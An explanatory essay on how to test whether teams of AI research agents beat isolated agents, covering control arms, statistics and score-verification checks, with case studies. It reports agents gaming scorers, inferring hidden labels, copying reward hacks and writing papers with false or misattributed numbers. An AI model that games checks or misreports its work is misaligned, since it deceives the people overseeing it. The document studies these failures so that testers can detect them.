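An arm is one of the conditions in an experiment. Wang and colleagues could separate teamwork from extra attempts because they ran independent agents alongside their teams, but a complete test needs more arms than those two. For a budget of 120 agent-hours, they could look like this:

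| Arm | Set-up |
|---|---|
| One long run | One agent works for 120 hours |
| Isolated agents | Ten agents work for 12 hours each, with identical instructions and no contact; the tester keeps the best result |
| Isolated agents with directions | The same, but each agent starts with a different approach |
| One team | Ten agents work for 12 hours with a shared forum |
| Small teams | Two teams of five work for 12 hours, with no contact between the teams; the tester keeps the better result |

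Each subtraction then isolates something different:

| Subtraction | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Isolated agents − one long run | The value of starting afresh ten times over continuing one attempt |
| Isolated agents with directions − isolated agents | The value of variety at the start |
| One team − isolated agents | Coordination gain |
| One team − isolated agents with directions | What the forum adds beyond a division of the work that the tester could have written down in advance |
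| Small teams − one team | The value of keeping groups apart |

Testers most often leave out the isolated agents with different directions. Copies of one model tend to begin with the same few ideas, even when they are isolated. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that GPT-4o's product ideas were much less varied when each was generated in a separate session, presumably because a model that can see its earlier suggestions avoids repeating them, while a fresh session is likely to start with the most obvious idea.

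A forum may help for the same reason. If an agent sees that another agent has claimed the obvious approach, it picks a different one. A list of ten approaches, handed out before the start, might provide most of this benefit for almost no tokens. Without an arm that gets the list but no forum, the tester would credit the whole benefit to communication. If the list helps, the team should get it too, so that the forum is again the only difference between the two arms.

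The list may not help. In October 2025, Zou and colleagues reported that among research agents using the same model, those that explored more varied approaches tended to score better, but their later comparison did not confirm this.

The long run is the hardest arm to complete because it takes five days even for a budget of ten agents. A shorter alternative is to record one agent's score at 6, 12 and 24 hours. If the score has levelled off, as it nearly had on Graph Node Classification, there is little reason to continue the run.

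The isolated agents need as many submissions as the team members and equally detailed feedback. Otherwise, the difference between the two groups' results measures unequal access to the verifier.

### The 18-agent physics swarm and its isolated arm

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a good model for writing the control's instructions in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*. Their problem concerns a state of matter in which electrons in a flat energy band behave collectively. The energy gap is the energy needed to disturb that state, and a larger gap lets the state survive at higher temperatures.

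The agents started from a known band and could adjust up to 756 coefficients that change the amplitude and phase of the electrons' waves. A scoring service then solved the quantum equations for small clusters of electrons and rejected any band in which the state broke down. The score is the lowest ratio of the new gap to the original across several clusters, so a candidate can't win through a quirk of one cluster size.

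The swarm was a flat team of 18 Claude Opus 5.5 agents with a message board, direct mail, and access to each other's results. Two isolated agents worked on the same problem at the same time. Every agent had the same brief and tools, a quota of 500 evaluations and a 48-hour deadline. The researchers generated all the prompts from one template and published the exact differences. The isolated agents' prompt left out the mail command, the rules on criticising colleagues and avoiding crowded directions, and the advice to read the board and choose work that nobody else was doing. The researchers instead told these agents that they worked independently and should not look for other agents' files.

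Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison with swarms of five and 48, so six isolated agents worked on this starting band in all:

| | Swarm of 18 | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 10.56 | 1.11 and 1.74; the six ranged from 1.11 to 3.20 |
| Evaluations per agent | 108 | 436 on average over the six |
| Tokens per agent | 25 million | 57 million on average over the six |
| Tokens in total | 458 million | 70 to 143 million for each pair |

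Zhang and colleagues conclude that the swarm did not win through a larger token budget, because each swarm agent used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. But the whole swarm produced the result, and it used at least three times as many tokens as any pair of isolated agents. When the swarms of 18 and 48 had used as many tokens as their two isolated agents, they were behind them. The swarm of 48 was at 1.4, while its isolated agents had reached 2.4. This cut-off puts a large group at a disadvantage because its members had barely begun, but it shows that the larger swarms' advantage was in the final result and the time it took.

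The comparison lacks a control for the best of 18 isolated agents, but the normal model gives a rough estimate of that score. The six isolated agents averaged 2.06 with a standard deviation of 0.70, and a(18) is about 1.82, so the expected best of 18 is about 3.3. About eight isolated agents would use as many tokens as the swarm, and their expected best is 3.1. Six runs are a poor basis for extrapolation, but both estimates are so far below the swarm's 10.56 that extra attempts almost certainly don't explain its lead.

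The evidence for teamwork is weaker on a second starting band. An 18-agent swarm reached 15.62. Three of the six isolated agents never found a band that passed every test, and the others reached 3.60, 7.45 and 11.52. These scores vary so much that one of 18 isolated agents could quite possibly have come close to the swarm.

The logs give some idea of how the swarm succeeded on the first band. Large gains required changing amplitude and phase together, and different agents had found the useful amplitude and phase terms. One agent scored 1.3 with three amplitude terms. Another raised the score to 2.4 by keeping only one class of phase terms, and a third combined the classes that six agents had found and went on to reach 10.56. In the swarm, 45% of candidates changed both amplitude and phase, compared with fewer than 1% for the isolated agents.

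Zhang and colleagues also cite the breadth of the search. The swarm tried 38 distinct strategies in the first two hours, while the isolated agents tried six. This comparison is also confounded by the number of agents. Each swarm agent accounts for about two strategies and each isolated agent for three, so 18 isolated agents might well have tried more than the swarm did. The share of combined candidates doesn't depend on the number of agents in this way, so it is better evidence that communication mattered. Even so, telling a few isolated agents to vary amplitude and phase together would have shown how much of the gain came from that one idea.

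### How many runs each arm needs

Each of those swarms ran only once, so nobody knows how much a second swarm of 18 would have differed from the first. It helps that all six swarms, on two starting bands, beat both of their isolated agents. But adding agents to a swarm can't replace running more swarms. Agents that read each other's posts don't produce independent results, so a swarm of 18 provides only one observation.

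Even a single agent's scores vary more between runs than most reports show. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. The same agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness from its output, did not make the scores stable. For a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a test needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a difference of two points, and 36 to detect a difference of one. The rule of thumb n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)² gives the same numbers.

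Those scores are averages over 500 tasks, so they vary far less than a team's score on a single task. On Graph Node Classification, the standard deviation was 8.5 for teams of ten. At that level of variation, detecting a ten-point difference between two kinds of team takes about 12 runs of each. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 46 runs of each, or 920 agents in total.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues' ten teams per task were enough to detect only the large effects. On Borden Source Inversion, a single team averaged 3.4 points below the best of ten agents. But team scores had a standard deviation of 19.5, so the average of ten teams has a standard error of 19.5 / √10, or about 6.2 points, and the loss may be due to chance. If one counts only the variation among teams, the difference exceeds two standard errors on six of the eight tasks where a single team won, and on one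 of the four where it lost (Kimi-Linear Decode).

Pass-or-fail tasks need at least as many runs. Park and colleagues ran 64 single-agent trials of each game in their main test, and 20 trials for each team size. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Since teams are expensive to run, a tester should use the runs where they reduce uncertainty most. A pilot with a few runs of each arm gives a rough estimate of σ, which the tester can put into the formula to check whether enough runs are feasible to detect the difference of interest. When the repeats cover several tasks, the tester should compute the difference between the arms within each task and then average those differences.

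The choice of comparison also affects how many agents the tester needs. Running ten teams of ten and 100 independent agents on a task gives ten comparisons of one team with the best of ten independent agents, but only one comparison of the best of ten teams with the best of 100 independent agents. Repeating the larger comparison ten times would take 100 teams of ten and 1,000 independent agents on every task. With 200 agents per task, one team against the best of ten agents is the comparison to plan for, and the scores at larger budgets are a rough guide to how the results change with more agents.

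## Checking that a score is real

A group's best score may be too high because the submission was lucky or exploited a flaw in the verifier. Both are more likely in a large group because it makes more attempts. A shared log makes the problem worse because agents build on high-scoring submissions, including those with inflated scores.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents misjudge their own results by analysing the logs of 119 existing runs and comparing the agents' claims with the recorded scores. Results that agents read as improvements beat the run's previous best 16% of the time in the NanoGPT speedrun and 29% of the time in a set of chip-design tasks. In the speedrun, running the same configuration twice changed the loss by more than most of the agents' changes did, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not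 real.

### The best of a hundred equal submissions

Suppose 100 agents each submit a program that labels images, and every program would get exactly 80% right if the tester could try it on all possible images. The test set has 6,400 images, so the measured scores vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the expected top score is

80 + 0.5 × a(100) = 80 + 0.5 × 2.508 ≈ 81.25

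The winner appears 1.25 points better than it is, so the tester might credit the group with a discovery. In practice, similar programs fail on many of the same images, so their scores rise and fall together and the overestimate is somewhat smaller.

Scoring the winner on 6,400 new images removes the advantage it got from luck on the original ones. Its expected score is then 80%, and about 95% of the time it will score between 79% and 81%. Scoring it again on the original images doesn't help, because the same program gives the same answers and gets 81.25% again.

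Real submissions also differ in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of τ and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ, and both follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose the true quality of 100 submissions has a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 points. The top-scoring submission will appear about 1.8 points above average, and on average half of that lead will be real. If τ is 0.1 points and σ is unchanged, only about 4% of the lead will be real. A large team late in a run may be close to the second case, because by then many of its agents are submitting small variations on one script.

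Small test sets make the noise much worse. In one run that Li and colleagues logged, an agent was training a model to follow instructions better. The untrained model scored 0.473 on the full test, and a trained version scored 0.52 on a sample of 50 questions. The standard error on 50 questions is about 0.07, so the higher score was no evidence of progress. When the agent used all 541 questions, which cut the standard error to 0.021, it found that its training had made the model worse.

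### Three data sets

A tester therefore needs three separate sets of data. Agents can use the development set as often as they like to find out what works. The selection set decides which submission the group hands in. The tester uses the final test set once, on one submission from each arm, and reports those scores. The 1.25-point illusion arises in the selection set, so only data that played no part in the choice can remove it. A tester who scores ten finalists on the final test set and reports the best is using it as a second selection set.

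*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 135 research projects by AI agents had used held-out data during development. The final test set should therefore be stored where the agents cannot access it, rather than in a folder they are told not to open.

### The selection gap

A group can also produce a good submission and hand in a worse one. The selection gap is the difference between the best submission a group made and the one it chose. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured this gap on 14 of the harder MLE-bench competitions. Each arrangement had 24 hours on one machine with a single GPU, and all the agents ran on the open-weight model GLM 5.2. The agents reported a validation score with each submission, and the system chose the one with the highest score. The researchers also recorded which submission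 had the best hidden test score.

In their results, a percentile is the share of human entries that scored worse:

| Arrangement | Percentile of chosen submission | Percentile of best available | Selection gap | Medal rate, chosen | Medal rate, best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate | 63.6 | 67.4 | 3.8 | 45.2% | 47.0% |
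| Three independent agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that could message each other | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Three independent agents raised the best available submission by 2.5 percentile points. The submission the system chose improved by only 1.3 points, well within the margin of error, and won slightly fewer medals. The 2.5-point rise is also uncertain, but the difference between the two is clearer in a 12-hour version of the comparison, where three agents raised the best available submission from 63.2 to 70.4 and the chosen one only from 58.8 to 59.8.

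The agents that could message each other scored significantly lower than a single agent, by 7.6 points. But their best available submission was less than a point behind, so nearly all of the loss came from choosing the wrong submission to hand in. A tester who saw only the final score would probably conclude that messaging had made the research worse.

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the validation scores were not comparable. Each independent agent chooses which training data to hold back for validation, and an agent that happens to hold back easy examples reports a high score. Other results in the study fit this hypothesis. On a larger set of 29 tasks, the gap was 1.9 points for one long session and 6.8 points for the best of several independent short runs.

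The researchers also tried to narrow the gap in the independent runs. Starting every run from the same simple program, with the same validation method, cut it from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the best available submission fell from 68.0 to 63.3, and the chosen one got slightly worse, falling from 62.6 to 61.2, so a smaller gap does not by itself mean a better result. The researchers also had the harness set aside validation data and hide the answers from the agents. This left a gap of 4.5 points and did not improve the chosen submission either, perhaps because the agents had less data to train on.

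A comparison of groups should report both the test score of the submission each group chose and the highest test score among all its submissions. The first shows what the group delivers without help, and the second is an upper limit on what it could score with better selection. Better selection could not close the whole gap between them, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

### False claims in finished papers

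When the output is a paper, the tester has to check its claims as well as its score. For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents, each working alone with no time limit, attempted all 15. A judging agent running on GPT-6 Astra compared each paper the agents wrote with its code and logs.

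None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The check is strict, because a submission could fail on a single item. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 it reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and in 68 it claimed work that the agent had not done. Six of the nine agents never passed the check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

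The most successful agent used the same model as the judge, which is a reason for caution. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different model regrade 30 of the submissions. The second judge ranked the developers' agents in the same order but passed twice as many submissions. If that ratio held for all 135, most would still fail, but the count of 114 failures depends on the judge.

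Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Invented numbers were less common. The obvious automatic check, searching the logs for each reported number, accepts 87 to 95% of the misattributed ones. A large group's logs contain even more numbers that could match by chance.

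Their own program also checks whether the text around a number identifies the right result. Human readers agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. It can therefore shorten the list of numbers that a person has to check, but it could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were fine too.

The agents checked their own work poorly. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the logs and found that in 58 the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was complete. One agent wrote a program to confirm that all its experiments had finished, but based it on the list of experiments it had launched instead of its original plan. The program reported that 41 out of 41 had finished, although four planned experiments had never run. Agents that review each other's papers, as in some of the largest runs, could miss such errors if they read only the text.

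### How a shortcut spreads through a team

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Single agents do it, and so did the nine-agent team described in the next section. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see their teammates reward hacking.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed the agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of four and 16, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the earlier submissions were all honest.

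Those agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, and some problems may be easier to cheat on. A later experiment, in which Vaid wrote the record, is a fairer comparison. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with the same model, and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1. The rate without a cheat in the record was as high as 44% presumably because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents who read that sentence cheated with no cheat to copy, compared with four of 68 who did not read it.

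Many agents still cheated after an earlier cheat had been caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate in the team's chat worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

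In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when Vaid gave the networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents broke the rule. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments made cheating unusually attractive because honest work always failed. A sound verifier gives agents less reason to cheat, though a team that has run out of honest improvements may be in a similar position to the agents in these experiments.

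Copying complicates comparisons between a team and an independent arm. If the tester takes only the top score, one cheating agent can win for either side. Once the tester disqualifies the cheats, the independent arm still has most of its honest submissions, but a team that copied the shortcut may have hardly any. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which should keep the system from approving most shortcuts.

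### Six checks, in order

The first two checks below apply to every submission, and the later ones take too many resources to run on more than a few finalists. A tester needs several of them because each misses some false scores. *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026) describes a system that combines several. The system keeps a change only if the score improves and every automatic check passes, measures speed on fresh inputs, uses an adversarial reviewer for some programs, and scores the final version on held-out problems after the run.

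The first check is to score submissions outside the sandboxes. This prevents tampering, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the task. In three of the 30 MLE-bench tasks that Brilliantov and colleagues used, the benchmark's preparation scripts had put the test answers among the agents' files. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times from programs that passed the correctness checks but were not really better. Its researchers responded by adding rules to the agents' instructions. Such rules are worth adding, but Vaid's agents had one and often broke it.

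The scoring service should then limit its feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had it reply only whether a submission had beaten the best so far. Across eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better. The restriction also limits how far a score can be from the truth. If the group makes T submissions, the selection set has n examples, and δ is the accepted chance of error for that improvement, the accuracy at the jth improvement is off by at most

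ε = √( ln(2M / δ) / 2n ), where M = C(T − 1, j − 1)

M is the number of different sequences of replies that could have led to that improvement. With 50 submissions, 5,000 examples and a total error chance of 5% shared among seven improvements, the seventh score is within 4.7 points of its true value. With 10,000 submissions, the limit rises only to about 7.4 points, so overfitting stays limited even for a very large group, provided it sees nothing but these replies.

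Even with limited feedback, a worthless change that scores higher by luck still gets a "yes". Limited feedback also fails if the agents can reach the data another way. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. They argue that in ordinary use, repeated testing on one dataset causes surprisingly little overfitting, because successful methods tend to be simple combinations of familiar choices.

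Next, the tester should copy only each finalist's submitted code into an empty environment on the tester's own machine and rerun it with new random seeds. The rerun exposes lucky seeds, results from a different version of the script, and dependence on leftover files. It should include several of the top submissions, since the truly best one may have ranked third. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that reruns its top few configurations on fresh seeds and promotes one only if it beats the baseline by at least two units of noise.

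*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that a few attempts are enough to choose a good program, but that ranking the set-ups that produce the programs takes tens of runs. The threshold for accepting a candidate also has to suit the number of candidates. Even then, a test's real error rate can be higher than planned. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) acknowledges that its acceptance test passed useless candidates more often than the intended 5%.

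Bertran and colleagues tried a more demanding kind of rerun, in which a fresh agent rebuilt the model from the training data and a very short description of the winning method (32 or 64 tokens in the main tests), without the original code. Honest results mostly survived, while those that exploited the validation data lost their advantage. The test caught every exploiting checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones. It would probably also reject a real improvement that takes pages to describe, such as a carefully tuned GPU program. An ordinary rerun wouldn't catch a submission that exploits a flaw in the verifier, because the exploit would work again each time.

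The fourth check is to remove the solution's components one at a time. A team's winning script may contain dozens of changes from different agents, some of which were kept only because noise made them look helpful. The kernel case study reports a 9.3-fold speed-up, but its researchers didn't run this check and acknowledge that they can't say which part of their system produced the gain. Removing one component at a time can mislead when components interact. If two changes do the same job, removing either one doesn't lower the score, so both look useless. If two changes work only together, as amplitude and phase did in the physics swarm, removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so each looks responsible for all of it. Testing 30 components with five seeds each also takes 150 runs, and with so many comparisons a few will mislead by chance.

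The tester should then try the solution on new data and, for training methods, on larger models than the agents used. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examined 53 speed-ups that language models had found for GPU programs. Sixteen (30%) did not carry over to a configuration that was not used to measure them. One program ran about eight times as fast as the original on the configurations it was tuned for, but 10% slower than the original on the new one. In three tasks, the instructions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and some candidates passed by targeting it.

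A failure on new data doesn't prove cheating, since a gain can be real but narrow. New data from the same source may also share the peculiarities of the old data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, data from a later year showed how much the results on the tuning year had overstated the gains. A change that speeds up the training of a small model may also do nothing for one ten times the size, so testing two or three sizes would show whether the gain shrinks as models grow. The cost usually limits these tests to the one or two most promising changes.

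Last, a person should read the winning solution. A reader may notice that a program solves an easier problem than the intended one, or breaks a rule that no automatic test covers. However, reading is a poor way to detect luck, and even an expert may miss problems in a long or unfamiliar program. The reader also needs the logs, because a script that looks clean may contain a setting that the agents chose by looking at test answers.

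Software can help people decide which logs to read. Shi and colleagues compared their automatic log analysis with the benchmark's own audits on 90 runs in which agents had trained language models. The analysis flagged 10 of the 11 runs where the auditors had found cheating and missed the other, whose crucial script was not in the log. It also flagged about a dozen other runs, partly because it checked for more kinds of rule-breaking than the auditors did.

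If a finalist fails a check, the tester moves on to the submission with the next-highest selection score. The tester should set this rule before the runs start and apply the same checks to both arms. Otherwise, the tester may check only a surprising winner, and the other arm may then win with an unchecked score.

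## A complete case: nine agents on one alignment problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a flat team of nine agents worked on an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents scored far above two human researchers. The task and set-up were mostly well designed, but the experiment lacked the control that would show whether teamwork helped.

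### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of that problem, with a weak model in place of the human. The weak model, or teacher, labels a set of examples and gets many of them wrong. A stronger model, the student, has to learn the task from those labels without seeing the correct ones. If the student imitates the teacher, it learns the teacher's mistakes too. The research problem is to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher.

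The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

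Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. An error of one point in the student's accuracy shifts the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when the gap is five. Wen and colleagues therefore chose two models with a large gap between them, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Both are small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

The researchers prepared three data sets. In the first, the student judges which of two chat replies is better; in the second, whether a maths solution is right; and in the third, whether a program is right. Each data set has one test set that resembles the training data and another from different or harder sources. The agents did their main work on the chat data, and the researchers kept the maths and code data for testing the finished methods.

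### Nine agents, 800 hours

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own sandbox. The agents shared a forum for findings and a store for code, and they started with working versions of several published methods. The researchers removed all the labels from the sandboxes. Agents could send their predictions as often as they liked to a remote scoring service, which returned the PGR.

The agents had no fixed workflow. In earlier trial runs, Wen and colleagues had prescribed a sequence of steps from idea to full training run, and the agents did worse. They rushed untested ideas into compute-heavy runs, whereas agents without a workflow tended to first use an experiment that needed little compute to check whether an idea could work.

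After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents and training together cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all the examples at half the learning rate, and scored 0.68. This was a small change to a method that the researchers had tuned themselves and that used only the confident labels. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to track the right answer, gave more weight to labels that agreed with that pattern, and combined 16 separately trained students.

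The human result is informative because the researchers used the same models, data and score as the agents. A week of expert work left more than three quarters of the gap open, so the problem was not trivial. But the conditions were not equal. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and started from the researchers' code. The comparison is good evidence that the agents found methods the researchers had missed, but it can't show which side would do better with equal time or money. Kirgis and colleagues, whose own agents failed at open-ended questions, likewise describe this as a verifier-scored task with a "bounded human comparison".

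### Assigned directions

The 0.97 came from a team in which the researchers had given each agent a different starting direction. The directions were short and deliberately vague. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) mentions one to try interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another to think about reweighting the data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a third, to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model already knows without using labels.

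A second team of nine agents started without directions. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, a little under 0.69, which was almost three times the human score.

To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which the student learns from its own predictions), data filtering and ensembles. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the agents were working on. Nine agents in nine families would give 3.2 bits, while six in one family and three in another would give 0.9. The undirected agents' entropy fell quickly as they crowded into a few families, especially self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

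This fits the tendency of copies of one model to start with the same ideas. But there was only one team of each kind, so it is unknown how much a second pair of teams would have differed. The researchers drew confidence bands around the entropy curves by resampling the agents, which treats the nine agents as independent observations even though they read the same forum.

In trial runs, the agents did much worse when Claude generated a large pool of specific research ideas before they started than when they were given vague directions. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice. Agents that had committed to those ideas wasted computation that they could have redirected after the first bad result.

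### Ways of sharing findings

Wen and colleagues also tried three ways of sharing findings among the agents. In one, the agents searched a database by keyword. In another, they used a remote search tool meant to allow more thorough exploration. The third, which worked best, copied every finding into each agent's sandbox, where the agent could browse the files freely.

The likely reason is that a search finds only what the agent thinks to ask for, and even with the more flexible tool, agents mostly typed keywords. An agent with local files could come across a useful result it wouldn't have known to look for. These comparisons come from development runs, not full-scale tests, so their results are only a reasonable default for a small team.

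### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to score well without learning anything from the teacher. On the maths data, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher's labels. On the code data, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Others identified which language model had written each program and which models tended to be right. Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main runs because it was harder to exploit in these ways.

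Agents also exploited the scoring service. Some trained many students that differed only in their random seeds, kept the one that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also inferred hidden labels by changing individual predictions and checking how the score changed.

Capping the number of submissions helped only when the cap was extremely tight, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any cap loose enough for normal research, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. These still worked because an agent needs only a few scores to learn a few labels. Returning a coarser score might have worked better, since changing a single prediction would then usually leave the score unchanged.

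Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries. But the researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch to the environment, so the researchers could have missed others. Even without cheating, 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could score their work on the test set an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, and they had no chat data left that the agents had never been scored on.

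The simplest local mode for rerunning the experiment may not prevent the agents from accessing the true labels, according to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the published code.

### From chat to maths, code and production

The maths and code data provide a better check on the methods. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' best methods from the chat data and applied them to each new set. They allowed changes to numerical settings, such as the learning rate, but did not let anyone add or remove components.

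The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and even the code score was about twice the human result. A lucky fit to the chat test set therefore can't explain most of its success. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

The researchers also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a set of preferences about helpful chat replies. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The method prompts the untrained student with several versions of each question, uses the answers to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, and trains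 on the corrected labels. On the production data, the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first.

The trial apparently did not include the 0.97 method, so it is weak evidence about that method. It is better evidence that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a large one.

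### The missing arm

Weak-to-strong supervision initially had several advantages as a task for comparing groups. A program could score the results, trials were short, there were many families of methods to try, and most of the scale lay above the best known result. It would be less useful now because a team that starts from the 0.97 method has almost no room to improve the score.

The main weakness is that Wen and colleagues report no control condition without communication; both teams of agents had the forum. Shared findings may have contributed a lot to the 0.97, or the best of nine isolated agents might have scored about the same with the same nine directions. The forum logs could show whether the winning method built on other agents' work, but not what the agent that invented it would have done without that work.

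An arm of nine isolated agents would have cost roughly another $18,000. A serious comparison would need several runs of each arm, and five of each would cost about $180,000, which may be why the researchers did not attempt one. Wang and colleagues later ran such an arm on other tasks, with a cheaper model.

### The August follow-up

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar set-up to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request so that the model complies. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes.

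Like PGR, the score on each benchmark is the fraction of a gap that the method closes, in this case the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets 0, so the agents couldn't get a high score by exploiting a single benchmark.

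The follow-up also corrected several weaknesses of the April design. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, which made it much harder to extract labels from the scores. Another copy of Claude read each method's code before the code could run. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing the result, so it could not invent a rationale afterwards. The researchers kept a separate benchmark hidden from the agents throughout.

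On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When one team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the team had not used, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

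The check on general ability disqualified a method only if the trained model did clearly worse on a test of knowledge, maths or following instructions. With these sample sizes, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count, so smaller losses could pass. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, which is unlikely to be chance even though each drop was within the margin of error.

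Such checks changed the result of a longer run, in which 12 agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against a set of ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. This put them at an even greater disadvantage than the humans in April. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which there were human ideas. On deception, for example, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. However, the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages the proposals of six researchers. Anthropic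 puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

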